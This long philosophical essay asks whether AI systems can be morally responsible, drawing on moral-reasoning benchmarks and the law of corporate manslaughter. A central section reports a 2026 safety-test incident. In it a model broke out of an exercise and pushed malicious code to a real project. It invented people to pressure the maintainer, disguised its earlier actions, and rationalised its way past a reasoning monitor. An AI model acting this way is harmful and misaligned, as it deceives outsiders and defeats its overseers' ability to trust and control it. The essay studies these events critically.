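By 2023, a model could write ethical advice that readers found about as useful as a professional's. This is impressive, but it shows only how readers judge the advice. A columnist's ghostwriter could write equally useful advice without believing it.

### Competence and good-looking answers

In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. "You can perform well but not understand," one of them, the philosopher Joshua May, told UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of May's university.

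A model's training data includes most of the published moral dilemmas, along with what people have said about them, so the model may reproduce the look of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), following Haas and colleagues, calls this the facsimile problem. Haas and colleagues want testers to write strange new cases, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want testers to reword the same question, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice. Finally, they want testers to vary the details of a case. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so a competent model's answer should change when that detail is added, but not when the lie is moved from a Monday to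 a Tuesday.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether a model's verdicts match human ones. Even this comparison can mislead. In research reported in Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), two older models' ratings correlated with those of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) add that the moral features of test cases are usually highlighted in advance. Their own method also tests whether a model can identify which details matter and can recognise that it needs more information.

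The most favourable evidence on 2026 models comes from a dispute about *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover, and even strong models covered only about 60% to 75% of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this test was unfair because nobody fits every relevant point into one essay, so they asked the models to write the lists instead. On 100 dilemmas, lists by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points and included many others that the philosophers had left out.

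Zhu and Lazar then found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After they had the criteria rewritten, the average score of 13 models' original essays rose from 71% to 89%.

One reason to be careful with these numbers is that AI models rewrote the criteria and marked the answers. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a tiny model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, almost as many as the best models. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have a lot of moral knowledge, but perhaps many of the points are so general that a stock list of considerations would cover them. No philosopher took the essay task, so we don't know what one would score. Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons.

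Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) reported a less favorable result in *Do large language models rank moral values?* If a model weighs wrongs against each other, its choices should form a ranking. Someone who thinks robbery is worse than lying, and lying worse than jumping a queue, should also think robbery is worse than jumping a queue. Wasson and colleagues showed five models pairs of short descriptions, each violating a different moral value, and asked which was worse. They varied the severity of the wrongs and the order within each pair, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

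Thirty-six of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking, but only eight did so firmly, meaning that the model gave at least 90% probability to the choice the ranking implied. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, swapping the order within the pairs changed the ranking or the places where it broke down. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the answers, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible set of values, with physical harm ranked as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. That ranking was largely a product of the averaging, which is a good reason to distrust studies that report only averages.

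This test is also seriously limited, because Wasson and colleagues switched off each model's reasoning mode and used the probabilities of its first word, so they measured something like snap judgement. People's moral choices also shift with the order of the options. But the finding is consistent with others, including an experiment cited by Zhu and Lazar in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Current models seem to identify the relevant considerations about as well as a trained philosopher does, but to weigh them less consistently.

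### Why ability might be enough

The capability view needs a theory on which abilities like these make an agent responsible. The best one available is probably John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's. Their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998) argues that people can be responsible for what they do even if everything they do has earlier causes. On their account, an agent is responsible for an action if the process that actually led to it, which they call the mechanism, is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

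For Fischer and Ravizza, a responsive agent has to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can make sense of. The agent also has to be able to act on these reasons, but it is enough that in some possible situation the same mechanism would lead the agent to do otherwise because there was a good reason to.

Suppose a delivery driver blocks a wheelchair ramp to save a minute. The driver knows why the ramp is there and would have moved for a traffic warden. Blame is appropriate because the driver could respond to reasons and ignored a good one. If the driver had stopped there because of a seizure, no reason could have made a difference, and blame would make no sense.

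This part of the account does not mention feelings or legal status, so if it is right, premise 3 is doubtful. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that current reasoning models already respond weakly to reasons, and that later models with a stable personality and continuity over time could act freely and intentionally.

Keshet applies a similar standard and reaches the opposite conclusion. A reasoning model may write out several candidate answers and keep the most common one, but Keshet regards this as statistical selection, in which nothing recognises a reason as a reason. That describes voting fairly, but it is less convincing for a model whose answer changes when, and only when, someone changes a morally relevant fact. Haas and colleagues' tests check for this pattern, so in effect they test whether a model recognises moral reasons in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. The ranking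 results count against current models, because a judgement that flips when the options swap places doesn't follow an intelligible pattern of reasons. This looks like a shortcoming that better models could overcome.

Tests of judgement provide much less evidence about the other half of the theory, acting on reasons. A model can judge an act harmful and do it anyway, as one did during a safety test in 2026. But that wouldn't excuse the model on Fischer and Ravizza's account, any more than weakness of will excuses a person, because this half requires only that the model could have acted on the reason.

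The harder condition for AI is that the mechanism must be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza think people make it their own by taking responsibility for it. They come to see themselves as the source of their actions and as fair targets for other people's blame, and they need good evidence for this view of themselves. Children develop it partly because adults treat them as responsible before they fully are. A chatbot will readily write that it accepts the blame, but it was trained on many apologies, so the statement is weak evidence that it has taken responsibility. Ability is most of what makes an agent responsible on this theory, but defenders of the capability view still need to explain how an AI system could take responsibility for the way it works.

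### Psychopaths

Psychopaths are a useful test for the theory because many of them can say what is right and wrong without caring about it. Aharoni and colleagues write that GPT-4 could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but that criminal psychopaths, who are said to "know the words but not the music", can do so too.

Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are morally responsible. Neil Levy argues that they don't properly grasp what is wrong with hurting people, so it is unfair to blame them fully. Matthew Talbert replies that a psychopath can see that the victim objects and gives the objection no weight, and that we blame people for exactly this contempt. Gary Watson takes a middle position. He thinks a psychopath's cruelty is truly their own, but that someone who can't take part in making and answering moral demands isn't fully accountable. Fischer and Ravizza hold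 that anyone who can't recognise moral reasons at all isn't morally responsible. In their view, the responsibility of a psychopath who recites moral rules depends on whether he recognises the rules as reasons or only knows that other people do.

If Levy or Watson is right, an AI system could write excellent ethical advice and score higher on benchmarks without coming any closer to accountability, because the benchmarks measure only whether it can use moral language correctly. Talbert's view is more favorable to the capability view, since it requires only that the agent can weigh reasons and dismiss some of them.

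Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are morally responsible, but courts regularly send them to prison, and criminal law generally doesn't treat the lack of a conscience as insanity. So someone can be accountable in Bovens's sense, facing questions, judgement and consequences, without caring about morality. This is a problem for the argument that AI can't be accountable because it doesn't care about others.

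But the comparison is limited, because psychopaths usually care about themselves. They would rather be free than in prison and rich than poor, so a court can punish them by taking away their freedom or money. It isn't clear that any AI system has interests of this kind. The example shows that an actor can be held accountable without caring about others, but not that this is possible when the actor doesn't care about itself either.

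### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raise a different worry in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), which is that an autonomous weapon couldn't act for moral reasons. They imagine a racist who eagerly enlists in a justified war of self-defence because the enemy army is made up largely of an ethnic group whose members the racist wants to kill. This soldier follows every rule and kills only lawful targets, as a decent comrade would, but does so out of hatred. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think we should be uneasy about sending such a person to fight. An autonomous weapon wouldn't hate anyone, but they argue that it would at best resemble a soldier who feels nothing about killing either way.

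This argument proves less about accountability than it seems to, because the racist soldier is fully accountable. If the soldier shot a prisoner, a court martial could demand an explanation and pass sentence, and the soldier's hatred would make the sentence harsher. People earn credit by acting for good reasons, but to be accountable they only need to have been capable of doing so.

The claim that machines don't act for reasons at all does matter. *Asymmetric Communication* notes that sceptics about AI moral agency distinguish acting for reasons from merely acting in accordance with them. A pocket calculator gives answers that accord with arithmetic, but it has no view about why seven and five make twelve. If an AI system is like that, there is no true answer to what its reason was, and whatever it writes when asked is just more output. That would undermine answerability, and with it most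 of accountability.

Whether current models are like that is partly an empirical question. Sekatskaya cites Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude models and found that routine language processing happens locally, while harder, multi-step problems pass through a shared internal workspace. Researchers can decode ideas from this workspace before the model writes anything, and its contents help determine what the model writes. This makes the calculator comparison look too simple. It doesn't show that a moral consideration determined the answer to any given question, and someone who thinks, as Véliz does, that reasons require feeling will deny that these are reasons in any case. But if researchers could show that a model refused to harm someone because its internal processing registered the harm, it would be odd to say that the harm played no part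 in the refusal.

### Two meanings of "reasoning"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "reasoning". In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) discuss which future AI systems the law might recognise as natural persons, the category that human beings belong to. They point out that reasoning can mean the ability to solve problems, but in law and philosophy it often means more. For Kant, they write, reasoning presupposes a moral capacity and a capacity to take responsibility for one's decisions.

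Appiah's newspaper column shows the difference between solving a moral problem and answering for a decision. When a reader asks whether to report a brother's tax fraud, Appiah and GPT-4o can both set out the considerations, and GPT-4o may do it better. But the reader has to decide, and will have to explain the decision to the family if the brother goes to prison. Appiah makes a smaller commitment of the same kind by signing the column. Angry readers can write in, the editor can question the advice, and Appiah can defend it or take it back. The experiments don't show that GPT-4o answers for its advice in this way, even if the advice is excellent.

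All the benchmarks described so far measure reasoning as problem-solving. Premise 3 is plausible in that sense, since a system could get better at moral problems without taking responsibility for its answers. It is false in the Kantian sense, because reasoning then includes taking responsibility. Alexander and Simon say that a system that could reason in the Kantian sense, act autonomously and keep the same identity over time would inherently be one that others could hold responsible. They don't think any current system qualifies. A supporter of the capability view therefore can't conclude from rising benchmark scores that systems are getting closer to the accountability that Kantian reasoning involves.

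Identity over time is a separate problem. Alexander and Simon cite John Locke, who called "person" a forensic term because we can hold people to account only if they are still the same person later. The reader who reported the brother will still exist at Christmas. A language model is one set of stored numbers running as a vast number of separate conversations, most of which end within minutes. Many of these conversations show the same recognisable character, but Alexander and Simon don't think that is enough for anything to answer for last month's advice. They suggest that identity might be easier to establish for a robot whose memory sits in its own body and can't be copied. Better moral reasoning wouldn't solve this problem, but better engineering of memory might, so a machine that lacks this property of persons now could gain it later.

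### A perfect score

Full marks on a test that meets all of Haas and colleagues' demands would be strong evidence that a model recognises moral reasons. The cases in such a test are new, and the model's answers must stay the same when a case is reworded and change only when something morally relevant changes. It would be hard to excuse a model that passed for lack of understanding, as Sparrow excuses child soldiers, unless Véliz is right that understanding harm requires having felt pain.

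A perfect score on a test of moral reasoning wouldn't show that the model acts on its judgements when it has a job to finish and nobody is marking it. We would need to watch what it does to learn that. If such a model did cause harm, it would matter why. It might have got a fact wrong, as careful people do. But if it knew the facts, understood why the act was wrong and went ahead, it would have met the conditions under which we most clearly blame a human. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a perfect score would therefore strengthen the case for blaming the model, provided that it had also taken responsibility for how it works.

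Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, doubts that this way of thinking about AI is useful. Its goal is "a simulator of a 'perfect' moral being", and Dai suggests that holding such a system accountable would just mean improving its picture of right and wrong. Dai contrasts this with a view of agency in which people form their moral character by acting. For example, a young man in France in 1940 has to choose between joining the Resistance and going home to look after his sick mother. There may be no correct answer for a test to reward, and his choice will partly make him who he is. A model, by contrast, can answer the same question thoughtfully many times without being changed by it.

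Excellent scores could also widen the accountability gap in one respect. A hospital that lets an untested system decide who gets a transplant is plainly careless and can fairly be blamed if a patient dies as a result. May and colleagues write in *Nature* that proof of moral competence would probably be the best evidence that a system will behave reliably on a large scale. A hospital that waited for such proof would have acted responsibly. If a patient still died wrongfully, the hospital would have a much better excuse, and the patient's family could fairly blame someone only if the system itself could answer to them.

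## An AI agent that attacked a real software project during a safety test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities, including hacking. In July 2026 it asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff deliberately left the internet connection on and switched off the developers' safety filters to see the most the models could do.

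In one run, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, went outside the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, software that anyone can propose changes to. It then invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

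UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times and counted 19 unsanctioned actions against outsiders, in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs.

UK AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. In several runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution, and nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also broke out of the exercise in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

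### Replaying the attack

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was deceiving "personas", meaning characters that the testers had planted. If it really believed they were fictional, it made a mistake of fact, and we usually blame people less for those. To find out whether it believed this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident at UK AISI with no connection to the real internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

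An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not involved in the exercise. They let the model continue from the edited summary, and separately asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

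With about four clarifications in place, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But its behaviour didn't change, and even with all 16 in place it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts. When the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack, it still went ahead in three of 25 runs.

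Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three, all made by Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, although it usually wrote that its surroundings were fabricated. Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that they were being tested, and nobody knows how much of the drop that explains.

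### Blame as a demand

What would it mean for Mythos 5 itself to answer for this? Much of the philosophy of blame goes back to P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). If a stranger steps on your hand, it hurts just as much whether they slipped or did it out of contempt, but you resent them only if they did it out of contempt. Strawson argues that we resent people for showing us ill will or indifference, and that in resenting them we demand that they treat us better. He contrasts this with an "objective" attitude, in which we see someone as a problem to manage, cure or train.

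Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) focuses on the demand. If someone is standing on your foot, you could point out that pain is bad, as any passer-by could, or you could tell them to get off. By telling them to get off, you claim an authority over them that you expect them to recognise. Darwall thinks we make the same kind of claim when we blame someone, so blame makes sense only when its target can accept the claim and hold themselves to it. The maintainer certainly had such a claim against whoever was behind the fake accounts.

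Gary Watson's "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) separates attributing an act to someone from holding them to account for it. We can attribute an act to a person if it shows what they value, and we can then call them cowardly or cruel without asking anything of them. Holding them to account adds a demand, often with a penalty, so it has to be fair to them. David Shoemaker later divided responsibility into three kinds, concerning a person's character, the judgements behind an act, and their regard for others, and argued that someone can be responsible in one of these ways but not another.

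The conduct is fairly easy to attribute to the model in this case. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling it "a severe form of dishonesty", which is a criticism of the model and not just of the test. The replays support that criticism. All eight models faced the same scenarios, and Mythos 5 attacked almost twice as often as the next worst, so the setup can't be the whole explanation. But holding Mythos 5 to account requires a good deal more than attributing the conduct to it, just as we can call a horse bad-tempered without expecting it to explain itself.

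### Whether the model's explanation was true

The maintainer could reasonably ask why Mythos 5 did it. The explanation in the model's reasoning is that the maintainer was a simulated character. We can test this explanation by removing the supposed reason and seeing whether the act stops. If a driver blames their speeding on being late for a train, but drives just as fast on days when they have no train to catch, the train wasn't the reason. The replays come close to this test, and Mythos 5 did badly on it.

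Its arguments were also poor. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file that showed only that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many programmers do. Sometimes it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. That conclusion also let the model continue its task. They think this is a form of motivated reasoning.

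The evidence doesn't quite show that Mythos 5 knew the maintainer was real and lied. Its answers about harm came from a separate branch of the replay, in which it was responding to a question instead of working on its task. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked a question about the maintainer after every step of the attack, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, though it had found nothing to support this. It may have convinced itself. Its explanation would then be self-deception rather than a lie, though that would not make it much more useful to the maintainer.

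Anthropic had the same problem in a separate incident, when Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic first reported that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of the evidence without the history, were much more likely to see signs of a real system.

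A supporter of the capability view can reply that people explain themselves badly too. In an experiment by psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers choosing between identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, then said they chose it for its quality. We still ask people to answer for what they do, and hearings exist partly because first explanations are unreliable. Some models also do better than Mythos 5. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it took to be part of its exercise, but it attacked far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, as we would expect if its stated reason was at least part of its real one.

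A model is also easier to examine than a human defendant, because researchers can put it back in the same situation 225 times with the facts slightly changed, which no court can do with a person. But this supports the capability view less than it seems to, because the researchers had to work out for themselves why Mythos 5 probably acted as it did, and the model's own account mostly hindered them. For Mythos 5 to be answerable, it would have to give its real reasons itself, even if investigators could find them without its help.

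Future models might manage this, and nothing in the replays rules it out, but they might also get better at making excuses. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Anthropic found that it would have missed the software library incident because it accepted Mythos 5's argument that the environment wasn't real.

### Whether retraining is a sanction

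Strawson lists training among the things we do to people when we take the objective attitude towards them, and Anthropic's response to its models' misconduct largely fits that description. The company worked on fixing or removing training exercises that reward bad behaviour, expanded the training meant to make models act well, and wrote new tests. These measures are sensible, but they resemble the way a manufacturer fixes a faulty product.

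One way to tell a sanction from a repair is to ask whether it would have happened without the offence. A driver owes a speeding fine for one particular journey, even if they have since given up driving. Retraining is different, because Anthropic would presumably want to retrain a model even if it had attacked people only in simulations, where no real maintainer was wronged. So the retraining responds to the model's tendency to attack, and the real attack matters mainly as evidence of that tendency.

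Defenders of the capability view have a decent reply to this, because many human sanctions are also forward-looking. An airline may ground a pilot who fails a simulator check just as it would after a near miss, and medical boards suspend doctors partly to protect future patients. Kun's forward-looking view of sanctions fits these cases well.

But the pilot knows why the airline grounded them, can dispute the decision, and can resolve to fly more carefully. Retraining changes the model's stored numbers directly, without relying on any of these abilities. Darwall would add that if blaming someone would improve their behaviour, that is a reason to treat them as blameworthy, but it doesn't show that they are.

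A more capable model might narrow this difference. It might understand why Anthropic was retraining it, object if it thought the reason was mistaken, and refrain from an attack because it expected to be retrained. "Sanction" would then be a much better word for retraining, at least for people who think a penalty need not cause suffering. But a model that wanted to avoid retraining would also have a reason to hide what it had done, and Mythos 5 concealed its actions when only an exercise was at stake. People also hide offences to avoid punishment, and we still punish them.

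### Which Mythos 5 did it

Thirty-four of the 43 runs of Mythos 5 did nothing to outsiders. When UK AISI discovered the attack, staff shut down every run of the exercise within an hour of the alert, without trying to separate the runs that had done something to outsiders from those that hadn't. Even if shutting down a run is a punishment, it would have been strange for them to make that distinction.

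The runs weren't completely separate, either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with directions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found the accounts and used them. This would look like a conspiracy if people had done it, but since these were runs of a single model, it could just as well be one agent leaving itself a note.

The most promising candidate for an accountable actor is the model itself, which all the runs share. Defenders of the capability view could say that a model's runs are roughly like the different occasions on which a person acts. Someone who loses their temper at one dinner in ten is one person with a bad temper, and the 60% figure describes Mythos 5 in a similar way. It also doesn't matter much that the runs don't remember one another, because we hold people accountable for things they did while drunk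 and have forgotten.

This is a reasonable way to decide what to attribute to the model, but it works less well for holding the model to account. Someone who behaved badly at dinner can hear about it the next morning, feel ashamed and apologise. Information about one run of Mythos 5 reaches another only if a person or agent leaves a message. The model as a whole learns from an episode only if Anthropic trains it to, and training produces a different version.

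It would be odd to ask Mythos 5.1 to apologise to the maintainer, since this version rarely does this sort of thing. The more successful the retraining, the less the new version resembles the one that did wrong, and any stored copy of the old version remains unchanged. Human reform raises a milder form of the same puzzle, because a reformed burglar still remembers the burglary and can return what was stolen.

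Alexander and Simon's robot, whose memory can't be copied, would avoid much of this. But developers have little commercial reason to build one, because much of a model's value comes from running thousands of copies at once. Companies that copy themselves will raise the same problem for the law.

### Values that came from the developer

Suppose a later model gave its real reasons, understood its sanctions and was clearly the same agent from one month to the next. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that such a machine would still not be responsible, even if it had every ability we normally require of a moral agent, because of where its values came from.

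They rely on a thought experiment by Alfred Mele, in which a dean has brainwashers secretly give an easygoing philosopher the values of her most industrious colleague. The next morning the two are equally devoted to their work and reason about it equally well, but the brainwashed philosopher's devotion doesn't seem to be her own. Engineers choose a robot's values, so on this argument the robot lacks the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires, and we should hold the engineers responsible instead. If this is right, premise 3 of the personhood argument is safe, because no improvement in a model's reasoning can change how it got its values.

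The usual reply is that nobody chooses their first values. Parents, schools and neighbours give them to us, often on purpose, and we still become morally responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä can answer that children gradually come to question what they were taught. But a capable model might do that too, and the brainwashing example depends partly on somebody overriding the philosopher's earlier values. Mythos 5 had no comparable earlier values. Harry Frankfurt went further and held that it doesn't matter how people came by their desires if they now wholeheartedly endorse them.

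The July incident also raises doubt about whether responsibility passes back to the developer. The dean wanted a hard-working philosopher and got one, whereas Anthropic didn't want a model that would invent people to deceive a programmer. When Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning seen in the software library incident, it found no single cause, and such reasoning did not become more common over the training runs it examined. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

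If nobody meant to give Mythos 5 these dispositions, Anthropic can be blamed at most for training or testing it carelessly. As with Sparrow's commander, that is a different wrong from the deed itself. So the argument from installed values can excuse the model without making anyone else responsible for the deceit, and the gap that Matthias described stays open. To fill it, Hakli and Mäkelä suggest that a group of people and machines might be responsible as a whole, even when the machines in it are not.

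### Who answered, and to whom

UK AISI gave its first public account on 4 August, a week after it discovered the attack. It admitted that it had no system designed to monitor the exercise as it ran, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It promised to fix both problems. It also told GitHub, the website where the attack took place, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had approached.

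In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, outside experts criticized the test's monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said of this and similar incidents, "You just don't test without monitoring." Hobbhahn agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start, but he called the experiment good science and reasonable practice, and thought UK AISI was right to disclose the incident.

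Anthropic said little at first. On the day of the disclosure, it said that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to test AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It said more on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and published its full assessment on 23 October. UK AISI released its own findings the same day and summarized them in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

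Both organisations therefore explained themselves publicly in unusual detail, but the consequences were mild. UK AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR can ask hard questions and publish its verdict, but it can't fine anyone. UK AISI belongs to a government department, so ministers could impose changes on it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic tightened its containment and monitoring. It also reports that Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests, which is strange because an outside test had revealed the misconduct.

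Mythos 5 answered more questions about the attack than anyone else did. The questions came from researchers, who treated the answers as data about how the model works. Nobody asked the model to justify its actions to the project's maintainer, who had the best claim to an explanation. UK AISI and GitHub arranged for the maintainer to be notified.

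## The Herald of Free Enterprise: how a company came to be treated as responsible

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, and the ship capsized within minutes. According to the British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), 193 people died, five more than the official inquiry had confirmed when it reported in September 1987.

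The crew member whose job was to close the doors was asleep in a cabin. The officer who was supposed to check them left for the bridge without making sure. The captain couldn't see the doors from there, and under the company's standing orders a captain who heard of no problem could assume there was none. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers ashore had dismissed the idea. The company fitted such lights within days of the disaster.

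Barry Sheen, the judge who led the inquiry, blamed members of the crew and also the people who ran the company. Nobody there was clearly in charge of safety, and the directors had given little thought to what they had to do to run ships safely. In a phrase that List quotes, the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

List treats the disaster as a responsibility gap. The individuals involved fell asleep, hurried and refused small expenses, as people do every day, and their combined blame seems too small for 193 deaths. We could accept that nobody was to blame if a freak wave had sunk the ship, but the deaths resulted from the way an organisation ran its ships, so it is natural to want to blame the organisation.

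### Why the trial collapsed

An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing for 187 of the victims. In June 1989 prosecutors brought manslaughter charges against seven individuals and the company, by then called P&O European Ferries. The company's lawyers argued that only a human being can commit manslaughter. The trial judge, Michael Turner, disagreed and let the case go ahead. The prosecution still had to prove that this company was guilty.

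Since a company has no mind of its own, English courts looked to the minds of the people who ran it. In 1957 Lord Denning compared a company to a human body, with the people who direct it as the brain and the ordinary staff as the hands. A company could be guilty of manslaughter only if one of the people who directed it was personally guilty. The government's *Explanatory Notes* (2007) to the later Act describe this "directing mind" as a senior individual who could be said to embody the company. Very few people qualified. In a leading case, the judges held that the manager of a Tesco supermarket was too junior.

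In October 1990 Turner told the jury that there was too little evidence to convict the company or five of the individuals, including the captain, David Lewry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, the prosecution then dropped its case against the other two, the chief officer and an assistant bosun. Both had been responsible for the doors that day, but neither was senior enough for his guilt to count as the company's. The company could be guilty only if a director or senior manager was, and the law didn't let prosecutors add several people's smaller failures together.

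This rule favoured large and badly organised companies. The ferry company was unsafe partly because nobody was in charge of safety, which also made it hard to find anyone senior whose guilt could count as the company's. By the end of 1995 English courts had convicted only one company of manslaughter, and that company was run by one man. According to LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference (No.2 of 1999)* (2000), a case summary for London solicitors, the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2000 that a company could not be guilty unless an identified human was guilty of the same crime.

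### The 2007 Act

Parliament replaced this rule with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which came into force in April 2008. Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct falls far below what one could reasonably expect in the circumstances.

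The way senior managers ran the organisation must be a substantial element in the breach, so failures by junior staff alone are not enough. But no senior manager has to be guilty of a crime. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for England and Wales, *Corporate Manslaughter*, explains that prosecutors can now combine the failings of several people. A jury may also consider how far the evidence shows that attitudes or accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure.

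The ferry company would probably have been much easier to convict under this test. Managers were responsible for the rule that let captains assume all was well if they heard nothing, and managers had rejected the warning lights. The prosecution could have presented these facts as a single management failure, instead of looking for one director who was guilty of manslaughter.

Courts have used the Act in more ordinary cases too. In May 2008 Steven Berry, a Lion Steel employee, climbed onto a factory roof to repair a leak and fell about 13 metres through a skylight. When sentencing the company in *Regina v Lion Steel Equipment Limited*, Gilbart (2012) recorded that it had pleaded guilty to corporate manslaughter.

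The penalty is a fine, normally between £180,000 and £20 million depending on the size of the organisation. A court can also order the organisation to fix the problem and to publicise its conviction. Individuals cannot commit this offence, but prosecutors can still charge them with ordinary manslaughter.

The Crown Prosecution Service also says that prosecutors need not prove an obvious risk of death, because a company is not a living thing and so cannot foresee risks. English law therefore punishes companies for causing deaths without claiming that companies can think. The jury compares how people ran the organisation with a standard, and can convict the organisation if its conduct fell far enough short. This supports the capability view less than one might expect, because a company doesn't have to be good at moral reasoning to be guilty.

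### Pettit's three conditions

In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that companies can be morally responsible, and that the law's treatment of them as responsible is not just a fiction. He uses the ferry disaster as an example and proposes three conditions for being fit to be held responsible.

1. The agent faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
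2. The agent understands the options and has access to the evidence it needs to judge them.
3. The agent has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgement.

The ferry company seems to meet all of these conditions. It could choose whether to fit the warning lights, its captains had told it why they mattered, and it had the money and authority to install them. A toddler who opens a gate and lets a dog into the road fails the second condition, and someone who is pushed through the gate fails the third.

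These conditions are mainly about ability, like Fischer and Ravizza's account of individual responsibility. None of them requires pain, a body or legal status. An AI system that became better at judging its options would come closer to meeting the second condition, so if Pettit is right, better moral reasoning counts toward whether the system can be held responsible.

It is less obvious that a company makes judgements of its own, beyond those of its directors. Pettit argues that it does, using a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose a ferry company has three directors and a rule that a ship is safe if its doors are reliable, its crew is large enough and its hull is stable. The directors vote separately on each requirement.

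| | Doors reliable? | Crew large enough? | Hull stable? | Ship safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so under its own rule the company concludes that the ship is safe, although every director thinks it isn't. List and Pettit have proved more generally that, under fairly modest assumptions, a group that wants consistent views cannot simply adopt the majority view on every question. Its judgement on a question may therefore differ from every member's, even though the members' views still determine it.

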